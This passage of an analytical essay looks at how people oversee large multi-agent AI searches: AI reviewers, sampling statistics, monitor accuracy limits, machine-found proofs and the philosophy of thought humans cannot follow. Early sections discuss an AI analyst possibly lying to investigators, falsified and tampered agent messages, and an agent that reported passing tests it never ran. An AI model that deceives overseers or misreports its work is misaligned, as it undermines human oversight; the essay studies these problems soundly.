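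More seriously, an AI analyst could mislead investigators on purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol was a risky choice of analyst because about 5% of the agents in the incident were running the same model. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed a lie. Cotra says it would have been very hard to tell if the model had withheld the most worrying material.

Even an honest and accurate analyst can narrow an investigation. The writer Robin Sloan points out that a model asked questions about a set of documents answers those questions, while a person who reads the documents also comes away with new ones. For example, an earlier sweep for deception missed the falsified passages, and the investigators added a sweep for tampering only after follow-up work happened to turn up some cases.

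Despite all this, Wijk and colleagues say that a similar investigation would have been "completely infeasible" in the available time without AI. They also believe that a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Both judgments are plausible, but that researcher would need decades to read everything.

Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of overseeing agents appears to be growing faster than the help that better models provide. The analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, but the incident was still not easy to understand. He notes that this investigation had some advantages that later ones may lack, including agents that reasoned and communicated in ordinary language.

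### What a random sample can establish

Reviewers who can't read everything can read a random sample, which works well for estimating how common something is. In the final tracing test, 99 of 100 messages had an author in the set of transcripts, so the investigators could be about 95% confident that at least 95% of all the messages did. The size of the sample matters much more than the size of the collection, so a sample of 100 would have been almost as informative if the board had held six million messages.

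A sample can also show that a problem is not widespread. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) calculates how many transcripts a reviewer must check without finding a problem to rule out a rate above 5%. It assumes that human reviewers notice 80% of problems. At a true rate of 5%, a reviewer then has a 4% chance of finding a problem in each transcript. The chance of finding none in 75 transcripts is 0.96^75, or about 5%, so 75 clean transcripts are enough. An AI reviewer that notices only half the problems needs about 120.

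Rare events are much harder. Suppose that five of the 1,300 transcripts contain an agent that considered alerting a human, which is within the range the investigators found. The chance that a random sample of 100 transcripts includes none of the five is approximately

(1 − 100/1,300)^5 = 0.67

So someone who read all 100 transcripts with perfect attention would conclude two times out of three that it had never happened. At 104 hours per transcript, that reading would take more than five working years. A 95% chance of including at least one of the five would require a sample of about 585 transcripts, which would take 30 years to read.

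In a group of agents, a single transcript can be very important. While the organizer was active, it sent about 10% of all the work assignments on the board, but a sample of 100 transcripts had only a one in 13 chance of including its transcript. Its influence was easier to find, because nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work from it, either directly or through other agents. A reviewer with a small sample could therefore have found the organizer by tracing assignments back through the messages.

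### How reliable are AI reviewers?

An AI reviewer can read every transcript, so it doesn't miss rare events through sampling, but it can still overlook them. To measure how often this happens, Mohl and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 look for flaws in AI tests by reading transcripts of agents taking them. People then graded a selection of the same transcripts. The table shows the estimated share of flawed transcripts that each model flagged, taking the human grades as correct.

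| Flaw in the test | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Flagged by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent could get at the answer | 70% | 42% | 75% |
| The required form of the answer was unclear | 25% | 45% | 61% |
| The agent could pass by guessing | 93% | 44% | 93% |
| The agent's tools were broken | 74% | 17% | 78% |

A model that was good at finding one kind of flaw could be poor at finding another. Using both models caught more flaws but usually raised more false alarms. Even on its own, GPT-5.4 raised many false alarms about broken tools. Judging by its scores, only about one in six of those flags was right. Failed commands are common in these transcripts, and the model often lacked the background to know which failures the test's designers had intended.

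These percentages are rough because real flaws were scarce. The human graders may also have made mistakes or been influenced by the models' findings, which they could see. Still, the models found several real flaws that random checks by people would probably have missed.

Length makes traces harder to review because the evidence for a failure may be far from the place where it matters. *MASIF* (2026), a study of teams of agents, gives the example of an agent that reported passing its tests when it had never run them. A reviewer has to compare that report with the record of what the agent did, which may be much earlier in the transcript. People who checked the study's labels found 21 missed failures in 11 transcripts. The researchers also compared four AI judges. At least three agreed on 174 failures, but all four found only 81 of these. Some of the disagreement was about counting, since one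 judge might record a repeated mistake once and another every time.

Some questions can't be settled from one transcript, however well the reviewer reads it. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied whether monitors can tell that an assistant has given a user someone else's personal data. If the assistant states a plausible but wrong address, nothing in the conversation gives the mistake away. Xu expresses the limit as

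accuracy ≤ 1/2 + D/2

Accuracy here is the average of the share of leaks that the monitor catches and the share of clean conversations that it approves. D measures how different leaking and clean conversations look overall, on a scale from 0 to 1. When D is 0, no monitor can do better than a coin flip. Similarly, finding out whether a model behaves differently when it thinks someone is watching requires comparing two runs. The investigators at OpenAI could not make such comparisons for the main model in the incident because they had no way to run it.

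The models in Xu's tests also missed leaks that were easy to see. In the simplest version, the assistant gave the wrong kind of information, such as a blood type instead of a delivery address. A 20-line program scored 100%, but nine language models averaged 60.9%. In a related comparison, telling the models to check whether the information was the right kind for the question raised their average from 58.9% to 83.8%.

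The models in Xu's study were fairly old, the newest from the generation of Claude Sonnet 4, and current ones may do much better. In *VADE* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra reviewed 50 finance tasks written for testing AI, with access to the source documents. Each found all five problems that human experts had found, and flagged others that the experts did not confirm. The researchers recommend using the models as a first screen and having an expert check what they flag. However, these tasks were far shorter than an agent's transcript, and five problems are too few for a precise estimate of how often the models catch problems.

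Reviewers that agree can also all be wrong. Two leading models had approved all 40 sets of questions in the tests before Xu corrected them. A simple statistical check then found a bias that both models had missed, and correcting it overturned three of the study's findings.

Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, make the same distinction between agreement and correctness. They warn that AI reviewers can end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". To prevent this, their software, developed at the UK AI Security Institute, links each of a model's labels to the part of the transcript it describes. The main example is a research project in which one lead agent started subagents 79 times. Together, the agents generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them in the subagents' work. Reading all of it would take a person about 17 weeks full-time. The software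 divides the project into phases on a timeline, and a reviewer can click through to the original text to check a label. This makes false claims about the transcript easier to catch, but the links don't help a reviewer find anything the model failed to label.

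## Can people understand what a machine search has found?

Nobody is likely to read everything that thousands of agents write during a long search, but people can still study the answer. They may be able to verify that it is correct. They may also come to understand why it works well enough to explain it or use the idea on a new problem. Chess and mathematics are good places to look for both, because machines have found things there that experts missed, and people can reliably check those findings.

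### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Its activations still contain many human concepts, according to *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked in AlphaZero for concepts that human players lack and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

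To choose a move, AlphaZero searches a tree of possible continuations. The researchers compared the activations along the line of play it preferred with those along lines it rejected. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfies

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ is the list of activations in the preferred line, z⁻ is the list in a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If the activations are (3, 1) in the preferred line and (1, 2) in the rejected one, the weights (1, 0) give 3 and 1, which satisfies the condition. The researchers favored lists with few nonzero weights. Each list is a candidate concept, a quantity that AlphaZero's plan increases. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality.

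The researchers searched only positions where a stronger and a weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. This favors concepts that the program learned late in its training.

Next, they tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions, trained it on other positions that illustrate the concept, and tested it again. This worked much better than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples could bring the early version to a level that takes at least 10,000 training steps to reach through self-play. The teachability test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

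Finally, the researchers tested the remaining concepts for novelty. They recorded AlphaZero's activations on 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept's weights from the patterns in each set. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, names the four grandmasters as Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried about four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

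| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster brought a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king, so the detour is useful even though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, a sacrifice that loses if the pawn has not moved. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever". The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and solved two of four afterwards.

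Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both old ideas. The new part seems to be how AlphaZero combines them, and how little weight it gives to the usual rules about piece value and king safety. The combination may therefore be closer to an unusual strategy than to an entirely foreign concept. Schut and colleagues accept that novelty is hard to judge, because their method produces a list of weights with no description in words. They wrote the descriptions themselves and warn that these may be incomplete.

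The study is also very small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But whole-puzzle changes with that average and that split of rises and falls would have a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula, which makes the evidence weaker than it appears. No comparison group studied unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the lesson may only have encouraged the players to look for strange moves. The teachability test kept only concepts that another network could learn, so the results provide little evidence about concepts that are hard to teach.

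Even so, it is good evidence that people can learn at least some of what a machine has discovered. The grandmasters learned by studying examples of good play, without reading AlphaZero's whole search or seeing its activations.

### A counterexample that fits on a few lines

On July 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false. He had found a counterexample using Claude Fable 5, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

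The conjecture is about maps that move every point in space to a new point, using formulas built from addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If it is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map never folds or crushes space around any point, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* explains. According to the conjecture, it should then always be possible to reverse the map. The counterexample takes a point (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates, where u stands for 1 + xy:

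- u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all end up at (−1/4, 0, 0), so nobody can tell from the new position which point it came from. A reader can confirm this by hand. It takes a little longer to confirm that the determinant is −2 everywhere. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the result with Isabelle, a proof-checking program, in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. Others published checks in Lean, a similar system, on the day of the announcement.

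People could therefore be sure that the formula was right before they knew why it worked. The determinant of such a map could have had about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them cancel. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), by the Fields medallist Terence Tao, appeared a day later. Tao took a geometric explanation that was already circulating and rewrote it in more elementary terms.

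The main idea is to multiply polynomials. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) is the product of a linear polynomial and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three factors can be the linear one. A map that takes such a pair to its product sends all three pairs to the same cubic, so the original pair can't be recovered from the cubic alone. But if the roots change slightly to 1.01, 2.02 and 3.01, someone who knows that the linear factor was close to t − 1 can tell that it is now t − 1.01. So as long as the two polynomials have no root in common, the map can be reversed over short distances, though not overall. Tao adds an equation that guarantees they have no common root.

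A pair of polynomials has five coefficients, but a counterexample in three dimensions can have only three free numbers. Tao's equation reduces the number of free coefficients to four, and a restriction on the cubic reduces it to three. Tao must then show that the remaining pairs have the same structure as ordinary three-dimensional space. They do for one kind of restriction, and working through the algebra gives essentially the same formula that Alpöge announced. Tao can prove this last step but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

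Tao's account doesn't draw on Fable's reasoning trace, although he did use an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some calculations. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, doesn't get as far as Tao's account. It explains which combinations of variables appear in the formula but leaves the coefficients as an open problem.

### The unit distance problem

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946, Paul Erdős used a square grid to get many such pairs. On a large grid, most points have 12 others at a distance of exactly 5, including the one three steps right and four up. At a distance of √65, there are 16. Shrinking the grid turns the chosen distance into one unit. With larger grids and well-chosen distances, the number of pairs grows slightly faster than n.

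Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model found arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. In one worked version, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value disproves the conjecture.

Before the announcement, OpenAI staff asked the mathematician Daniel Litt to check the proof, and he writes that it did not take him long to become convinced. No formal version in Lean existed at first, according to *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Litt and eight others also produced a shorter proof for people to read, which they published with their comments. In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, W. T. Gowers suggests that a few hints would take an expert much of the way to the solution:

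1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Take the best known construction and generalize it.
3. Use a series of larger and larger number systems, but keep certain building blocks of those systems small.

The second hint makes sense once a mathematician treats the points of Erdős's grid as complex numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the whole numbers of much richer systems. Many elements of a suitable system have size exactly 1, and each gives a direction in which points can have a neighbor one unit away. An existing theorem gives an endless series of suitable systems.

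Gowers also proposes a way to measure how difficult a proof is, roughly

2^k + t

where k is the length in bits of the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof, and t is the time the expert would then need. The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every possible sequence, and ten bits already allow 1,024 of them. Gowers guesses that k is fairly small for this proof, though he says that he is speculating. If he is right, people can learn the main idea quickly even though finding it required a long search through unpromising options.

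Thomas Bloom, another of the nine, explains why people had missed it. A good mathematician would have had to spend a long time on the problem, seriously try to disprove a conjecture that most experts believed, persist with number systems that looked hopeless, and know the relevant theory. Each of these was unlikely, but none required a concept that people lack.

Will Sawin then improved the proof. The model had used several prime numbers in each number system, and he noticed after reading its proof that one was enough. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Bloom, Sawin and their colleagues also used similar techniques to solve another of Erdős's problems, the sum-product conjecture. This is strong evidence of understanding because they had to apply the idea to something new, which is also why the grandmasters' second set of puzzles was a better test than the first.

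#### What the trace added

OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's trace, the rewritten summary mentioned earlier. Alon and colleagues quote a passage from it about whether the great complexity of some algebraic arrangements of points could be "a source of possible counterexamples". The passage then reads, "Number fields deserve a closer look," which seems to be where the main idea first appears.

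The trace was less helpful with a smaller question. The model had based its number systems on the number 3, when 2 would have been simpler. The mathematicians couldn't work out why. They found only a line in the trace about "nuisances" that occur with 2 and disappear with 3.

Gowers saw no obvious sign in the trace that the model searches less efficiently than people do, but he adds that a lot more thought could be happening behind each written step. The mathematicians could confirm and improve the proof without settling whether this happened, because the proof's correctness does not depend on how the model found it.

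### Proofs from much larger searches

The Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations that describe how fluids flow can ever "blow up" by predicting infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports OpenAI's announcement on September 8, 2026, that 10,000 agents searching for a proof had found a case in which this happens.

According to OpenAI figures that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, the search took about 88 hours, and the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens. If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours in total, or about a century of continuous work for a single agent. One person reading at 240 words a minute would need roughly 3,400 working years to read everything the agents wrote.

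GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours writing the proof in Lean and verifying it. Passing this check "all but guarantees" that a proof is correct, according to Scientific American. Hartnett writes in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* that people can also split a problem into small parts, solve them separately and combine the results, confident that each part is right. A group can therefore be sure of a proof that no member has studied in full, although philosophers disagree about whether a proof that nobody can survey is a proof in the usual sense.

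People cannot use Lean to check whether the theorem they proved is the one they wanted. OpenAI's result applies to a fluid under an outside force. Scientific American reports that this solves the problem as the Clay Mathematics Institute wrote it, but that many experts had imagined it without such a force. At the time, it was unclear whether anyone could extend the method to that case. Tao wrote in a blog post that Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof in November that needs no outside force, also with a great deal of help from AI.

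Experts recognized the approach behind OpenAI's proof because Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed it. Buckmaster insists that the two should get credit for the key ideas. The result also has a simple physical picture, which Smithsonian Magazine describes as a vortex that spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI published a written account, a paper and the Lean code, so mathematicians could study the argument without going through 130 billion tokens.

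But the proof cannot settle a dispute about where OpenAI got the approach. According to Live Science, Buckmaster says the company took it up after hearing about unpublished work by Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI says rumors helped inspire its effort but denies having seen the work. Resolving the dispute would require evidence about the search itself, such as what people told the agents and what the agents could access. A correct proof also doesn't show whether the agents did anything improper while searching for it.

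OpenAI's next large result concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe and Witten explain in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* that quantum mechanics gives particles no definite path, and that physicists also describe much of nature in terms of fields. Yang–Mills theory applies quantum mechanics to the fields behind the strong nuclear force. Physicists have used it for decades, but mathematicians had never shown that it is well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that it is on October 26, 2026. The proof covers half of the prize problem. The other half, about the smallest possible mass of a particle in the theory, was still open in late November.

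A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) also object that OpenAI did not properly credit the earlier human work the proof rests on. To make that objection, they had to understand the argument well enough to recognize where its ideas came from, which they could not have learned from the computer check.

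#### Is an answer enough?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, had made a similar point in June when he praised the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. He told Leiden University (2026) that the goal of mathematical research is "human understanding of mathematics".

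People can understand a solution and still miss discoveries they would have made while looking for one, so the speed with which they understood the Jacobian counterexample doesn't fully answer this concern. In a comment that Willison reposted in September, Tao writes that even a rumor that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to "flatten" it before the original project reaches its full potential. Bloom says that mathematicians learned something from the unit distance result about how far number theory can be used in geometry, but that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools. A proof that Erdős was right would probably have needed some, but no such proof was possible because the conjecture was false. Nobody knows what people would have discovered if they had spent longer on it.

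### Answers without a reliable check

In each of these mathematical cases, people could verify the result without following the search that produced it, and at least some experts could also explain the result's main ideas. But these cases were favorable because they involved famous problems with definite answers, and experts already had theories that could help them understand the solutions. A company also has little reason to announce a discovery that nobody can confirm.

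Checks in science are less certain but still useful. One example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that nobody knows what complicated statistical associations it uses, but that they seem to work. Researchers can compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. Mitchell still wants models to be right for the right reasons, because people may also rely on them for questions where no such comparison is possible.

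Long-range plans are one example. A model might compare thousands of ways to protect a coast from flooding over the next 50 years and recommend one. Engineers could check its costs and test its flood walls in a simulation. But only one plan will go ahead, so nobody will see how the others would have turned out, and a good result might be due as much to mild weather as to the plan. Engineers could check predictions for the first few years, but a plan can do well for a decade and then fail. In chess, by contrast, players can return to the same position and try a different move as often as they like.

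Judgments of value are even harder to check. A model might advise a hospital to spend its money on treating a few people in severe pain instead of many people with mild pain. Doctors can check the number of patients, the cost of the treatments and how well they work, but they can't measure how much mild pain is as bad as one person's severe pain. If they disagree with the model and can't follow how it weighed the two, they may have missed a good argument or the model may have made a bad one, and they can't find out which by putting three points into a formula.

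## Could there be thought that no human could follow, even in principle?

Engineers who cannot follow a model's reasons for choosing a flood plan may just need more time, or the reasons may depend on something no human mind could take in. Philosophers argued about whether such thought could exist long before there were reasoning models. Here, "in principle" means with unlimited time, paper and patience, but with the human mind as it is.

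### A billion simple steps

One argument against the possibility of such thought is that a person can carry out any computation by hand. A forward pass consists of multiplications, additions and a few other simple operations. With enough paper, someone could work through them all and reproduce every token in a trace, along with any latent reasoning between the tokens. They could do the same for a parallel search by working through one branch at a time.

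A simple game shows how much this establishes. Two players take turns removing one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find who wins from a heap of a billion, a computer labels every size, starting with the smallest. An empty heap is "lost" for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last counter. Any other size is "won" if the player to move can leave the opponent a "lost" size, and "lost" otherwise. Sizes 1, 2 and 3 are therefore won, and size 4 is lost.

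The billionth label is "lost". A person can check any label by looking at the ones just before it. At ten seconds each, a billion checks would take one person nearly 1,400 working years. A team of 1,400 could finish in a year, since the labels are already written down and nobody has to wait for anyone else's result.

At the end, the team knows that the first player loses, but not why. If the rules changed so that players could take up to five counters, the team would have to start again. Someone who understands the game knows that the first player loses from any multiple of four, because the opponent can answer one with three, two with two, or three with one. With up to five counters, the first player loses from multiples of six instead. A billion is four more than a multiple of six, so the first player now wins by taking four.

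This game has a one-sentence explanation, but another game may not have a short one. Suppose a random table fixes, for each heap size, whether the player must take one, two or three counters. The players have no choices, so the winner depends only on whether the number of moves is odd or even. The only way to find the winner is to follow the whole game, which takes about 500 million moves. If three consecutive entries are missing at a point the game reaches, either player could win, because those three counters could be taken in one move or in two.

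Usually, no one can shorten the table either. There are 2ⁿ strings of n zeros and ones, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ descriptions more than 20 digits shorter, so fewer than one string in a million can have such a description. A short program might have generated the table, but running it would still take a huge number of steps and would not explain the result.

The random game contains no insight that someone who has worked through it could have missed. So a computation can lack a short explanation without containing any idea that people can't understand.

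The step-by-step argument shows that people can reproduce any computation, but following one also means understanding how it gets from the question to the answer. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* points out that a child in kindergarten could learn all the operations a computer needs without knowing why he was doing them. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) quotes a similar remark by the physicist Steven Weinberg, that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce "a mountain of computer tape" in which it would be hard to recognize turbulence or temperature. Somebody has to supply those ideas to make sense of the output.

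### Are people universal explainers?

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can explain anything that can be explained. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, Deutsch considers an explanation good if it accounts for what people observe and is hard to vary. The rule about multiples of four is hard to vary because changing the four to a five would ruin it.

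*David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, connects the claim to the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that one simple kind of machine can carry out any computation, given enough memory and time. It quotes Deutsch's statement that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers". On this view, a superior mind could be faster than ours or remember more, but people could make up the difference with time, notes and computers.

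The comparison with computers doesn't fully support Deutsch's conclusion. A person could work through the program of a superior mind by hand and produce all its answers, but might understand them no better than the child in kindergarten. Universal computation therefore supports the step-by-step argument but not the claim about explanation. The best evidence for that claim is the success of science so far, but it is one-sided because nobody can list the explanations that people have failed to find.

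On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer raised another objection, that some people seem unable to learn certain things, such as quantum computing. Deutsch replied that brain damage can be a hardware problem, but that a limit affecting 24% of the population must be a matter of software. If any failure to understand something can count as a software problem, no failure can count against universality, which makes the claim hard to test. It also matters how much of the software would have to change. If someone could understand an idea only after changing their whole way of thinking, that would give Deutsch some support but wouldn't help an auditor much.

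Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that only the laws of physics set insurmountable limits on creating knowledge, but he does not promise that understanding will come quickly.

### Could people recognize completely alien thought?

The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of completely alien thought makes sense. His December 1973 lecture *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* considers the view that two groups may think with concepts so different that neither can translate the other's language.

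Davidson starts with a quick argument that any evidence that we could never interpret some activity would also be evidence that the activity wasn't speech. He thinks this is right but unsatisfactory, since it comes close to making translation part of the definition of language. He also considers a chain of languages. English speakers might be able to translate Saturnian, and Saturnians might be able to translate Plutonian, even if nobody could translate Plutonian into English. But to know that the Saturnians were translating, we would have to rely on our translation of what they told us, and we might begin to doubt that translation.

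His main argument concerns truth. If an alien way of thinking is any good, its sentences must be "largely true but not translatable". Davidson denies that we understand truth in another language apart from translation. He relies on a condition that the logician Alfred Tarski set for any theory of truth. For every sentence s in a language, the theory must yield a statement of the form

s is true if and only if p

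where p is a translation of s into our own language. For example, "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Without a translation, there is nothing to put in place of p.

Partial failures of translation are different, because people can make sense of them when they agree about most other things. If a friend with good eyesight points at a ketch, a type of boat, and calls it a yawl, the friend probably uses the word differently. We can work this out only because we assume that the friend sees the same boat and has mostly true beliefs about it. Davidson argues that to understand others, "we must count them right in most matters". Even then, nothing may settle whether two speakers differ in their concepts or in their beliefs. If a model calls a flood plan "safe" and engineers call it dangerous, they may disagree about the facts or mean different things by "safe".

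The grandmasters who learned from AlphaZero shared the rules of chess and the goal of winning with the program, which is the kind of background Davidson requires. Language models share even more with us because they learned from human writing. But Davidson's argument is about language, and a network's activations are not sentences that anybody holds true. If a machine kept winning a game, that would be some evidence of intelligent processing, even if nobody had yet translated anything it computed. His argument therefore makes it doubtful that people could find a whole language they could never interpret, but it doesn't guarantee that they could understand every computation.

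### The child and the four-move checkmate

Thomas Nagel replied to Davidson in *The View from Nowhere* (1986), and Edward (2009) explains the reply in *Nagel on Conceivability*. We can imagine people whose mental age stays at nine for life, and who can never grasp some truths that we can. We can then imagine beings who are as far above us as we are above these people, and who understand things we never could. A review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books similarly suggests that we may be unable to grasp the concepts of a more advanced physics, just as dogs can't understand calculus.

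Edward thinks this explains why the idea is natural, but not what is wrong with Davidson's argument, since Nagel never discusses the appeal to Tarski. Edward has a better example. A child who knows the rules of chess watches a player resign. The other players explain that there was a forced checkmate in four moves and demonstrate it on the board. The child knows what a king, a move and a checkmate are but still can't follow the explanation, and tests suggest that the child never will.

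The child doesn't lack a word or a concept. Superior beings might likewise state a truth in English that no person could understand. Davidson could therefore be right that people can translate every language, and he could still accept that there are truths no person can understand.

An explanation with too many interdependent parts is a more realistic worry about AI than an alien language. It might consist of 10,000 familiar statements, and a reader might understand each one but never see how they fit together. It would be much shorter than an explanation with a billion steps, but one person still couldn't hold it all in mind.

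A defender of Deutsch could reply that the child could work through the checkmate with a pencil. In a four-move checkmate, the losing side replies three times. If it has ten legal moves each time, there are 1,000 lines of play, and the child could check that each ends in checkmate. But the child would then be like the team with a billion labels, certain of the result but unable to see how it comes about. Edward's example makes it easy to conceive of a permanent limit on understanding, but the example is invented and doesn't establish that adults have such a limit.

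### Can speed or numbers make a difference in kind?

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence is a large group of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system in many fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

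A human-like mind that ran a million times faster than ours could do more than a thousand years of work in a day. A person could have had any one of its early thoughts, but if a later thought depended on two centuries of study, no one would live long enough to follow it. Speed could therefore produce thoughts that no single person could follow, even if no step required a new kind of mind. Whether it would do so depends on how much teaching can shorten the study needed. Students now learn calculus in a year or two, though mathematicians took far longer to develop it.

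Adding people helps most when a problem has parts that they can solve and verify separately. A thousand samples followed by a majority vote can be divided this way, since the merge step is only a count. It would be different if one mind had to weigh a thousand findings together. People can hold only about four or five items in working memory, and a thousand findings form 499,500 pairs. A person could study any pair, but a machine with a much larger working memory might detect a pattern across all the findings. The obstacle for people would be how much the machine could consider at once rather than the number of branches, which is closer to a difference in quality.

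Bostrom believes in differences of quality mainly because of the gap between people and other animals. Elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than ours, and intensive training doesn't give chimpanzees our abilities. He infers that there may also be mental talents that no human has. Deutsch could accept the gap but reply that it marks the only threshold, which people have already crossed. Both are generalizing from one known case, so the comparison with animals can't settle whether there is another threshold above us.

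### A proof too long to survey

The four-color theorem gave philosophers a real example of a result that nobody could check by hand. The theorem is that four colors are enough to color any ordinary map so that no two neighboring regions match. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken published the proof in 1977, with help from John Koch. They supposed that some map needs five colors and considered the smallest such map. That map must contain at least one arrangement of regions from a list of more than a thousand, and each arrangement on the list leads to a contradiction. A computer had to check all these cases.

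Secco and Pereira (2017), in *Proofs Versus Experiments*, describe the philosophical conclusions Thomas Tymoczko drew from this in 1979. Traditional proofs convince mathematicians, can be put in a formal language, and are surveyable, meaning that a person can look over and check them. Tymoczko argued that the new proof was convincing and formalizable but not surveyable, since no one could verify the calculations in a lifetime. Trusting the proof meant trusting a machine, so he compared the computer run to an experiment and concluded that mathematics could now contain the same kinds of error as natural science.

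Paul Teller disagreed with Tymoczko, arguing that a proof doesn't become a different kind of thing because nobody can follow it, just as a good mathematician's proof is still a proof when a beginner gets lost. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied that human calculation also depends on experience, since people trust their own arithmetic partly because it has usually been right. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that the theorem rests partly on empirical grounds but thought a computer's report could be more trustworthy than a person's.

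Secco and Pereira note that Tymoczko uses "survey" in more than one sense, and they borrow a distinction from the philosopher Bassler. A proof is locally surveyable if someone can check each step, and globally surveyable if someone can grasp why the steps are enough to prove the theorem. Mathematicians could understand why the thousand-odd cases would prove the four-color theorem, even though they couldn't check all the calculations. In the counter game, the team could check every step and grasp why the steps are enough, and still never notice the multiples of four.

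People would also have less to check if the program were proved correct, as *Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986) proposes, because a single run would then settle the theorem. Gonthier, in *Formal Proof*, finds "a hint of defeat" in Appel and Haken's reliance on a computer, and presents his own version of the proof, which a proof-checking program had verified in full. A mathematician can understand why such a checker is reliable without following the cases it checks. Tymoczko's example therefore shows that a convincing argument can be too long for one person to check, but it isn't an example of an idea that people could never understand.

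### No human ever, or no human in time

Humphreys's definitions help to separate these claims. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all its relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. The relevant elements can vary, since one mathematician may need to see a step that another would find too trivial to mention.

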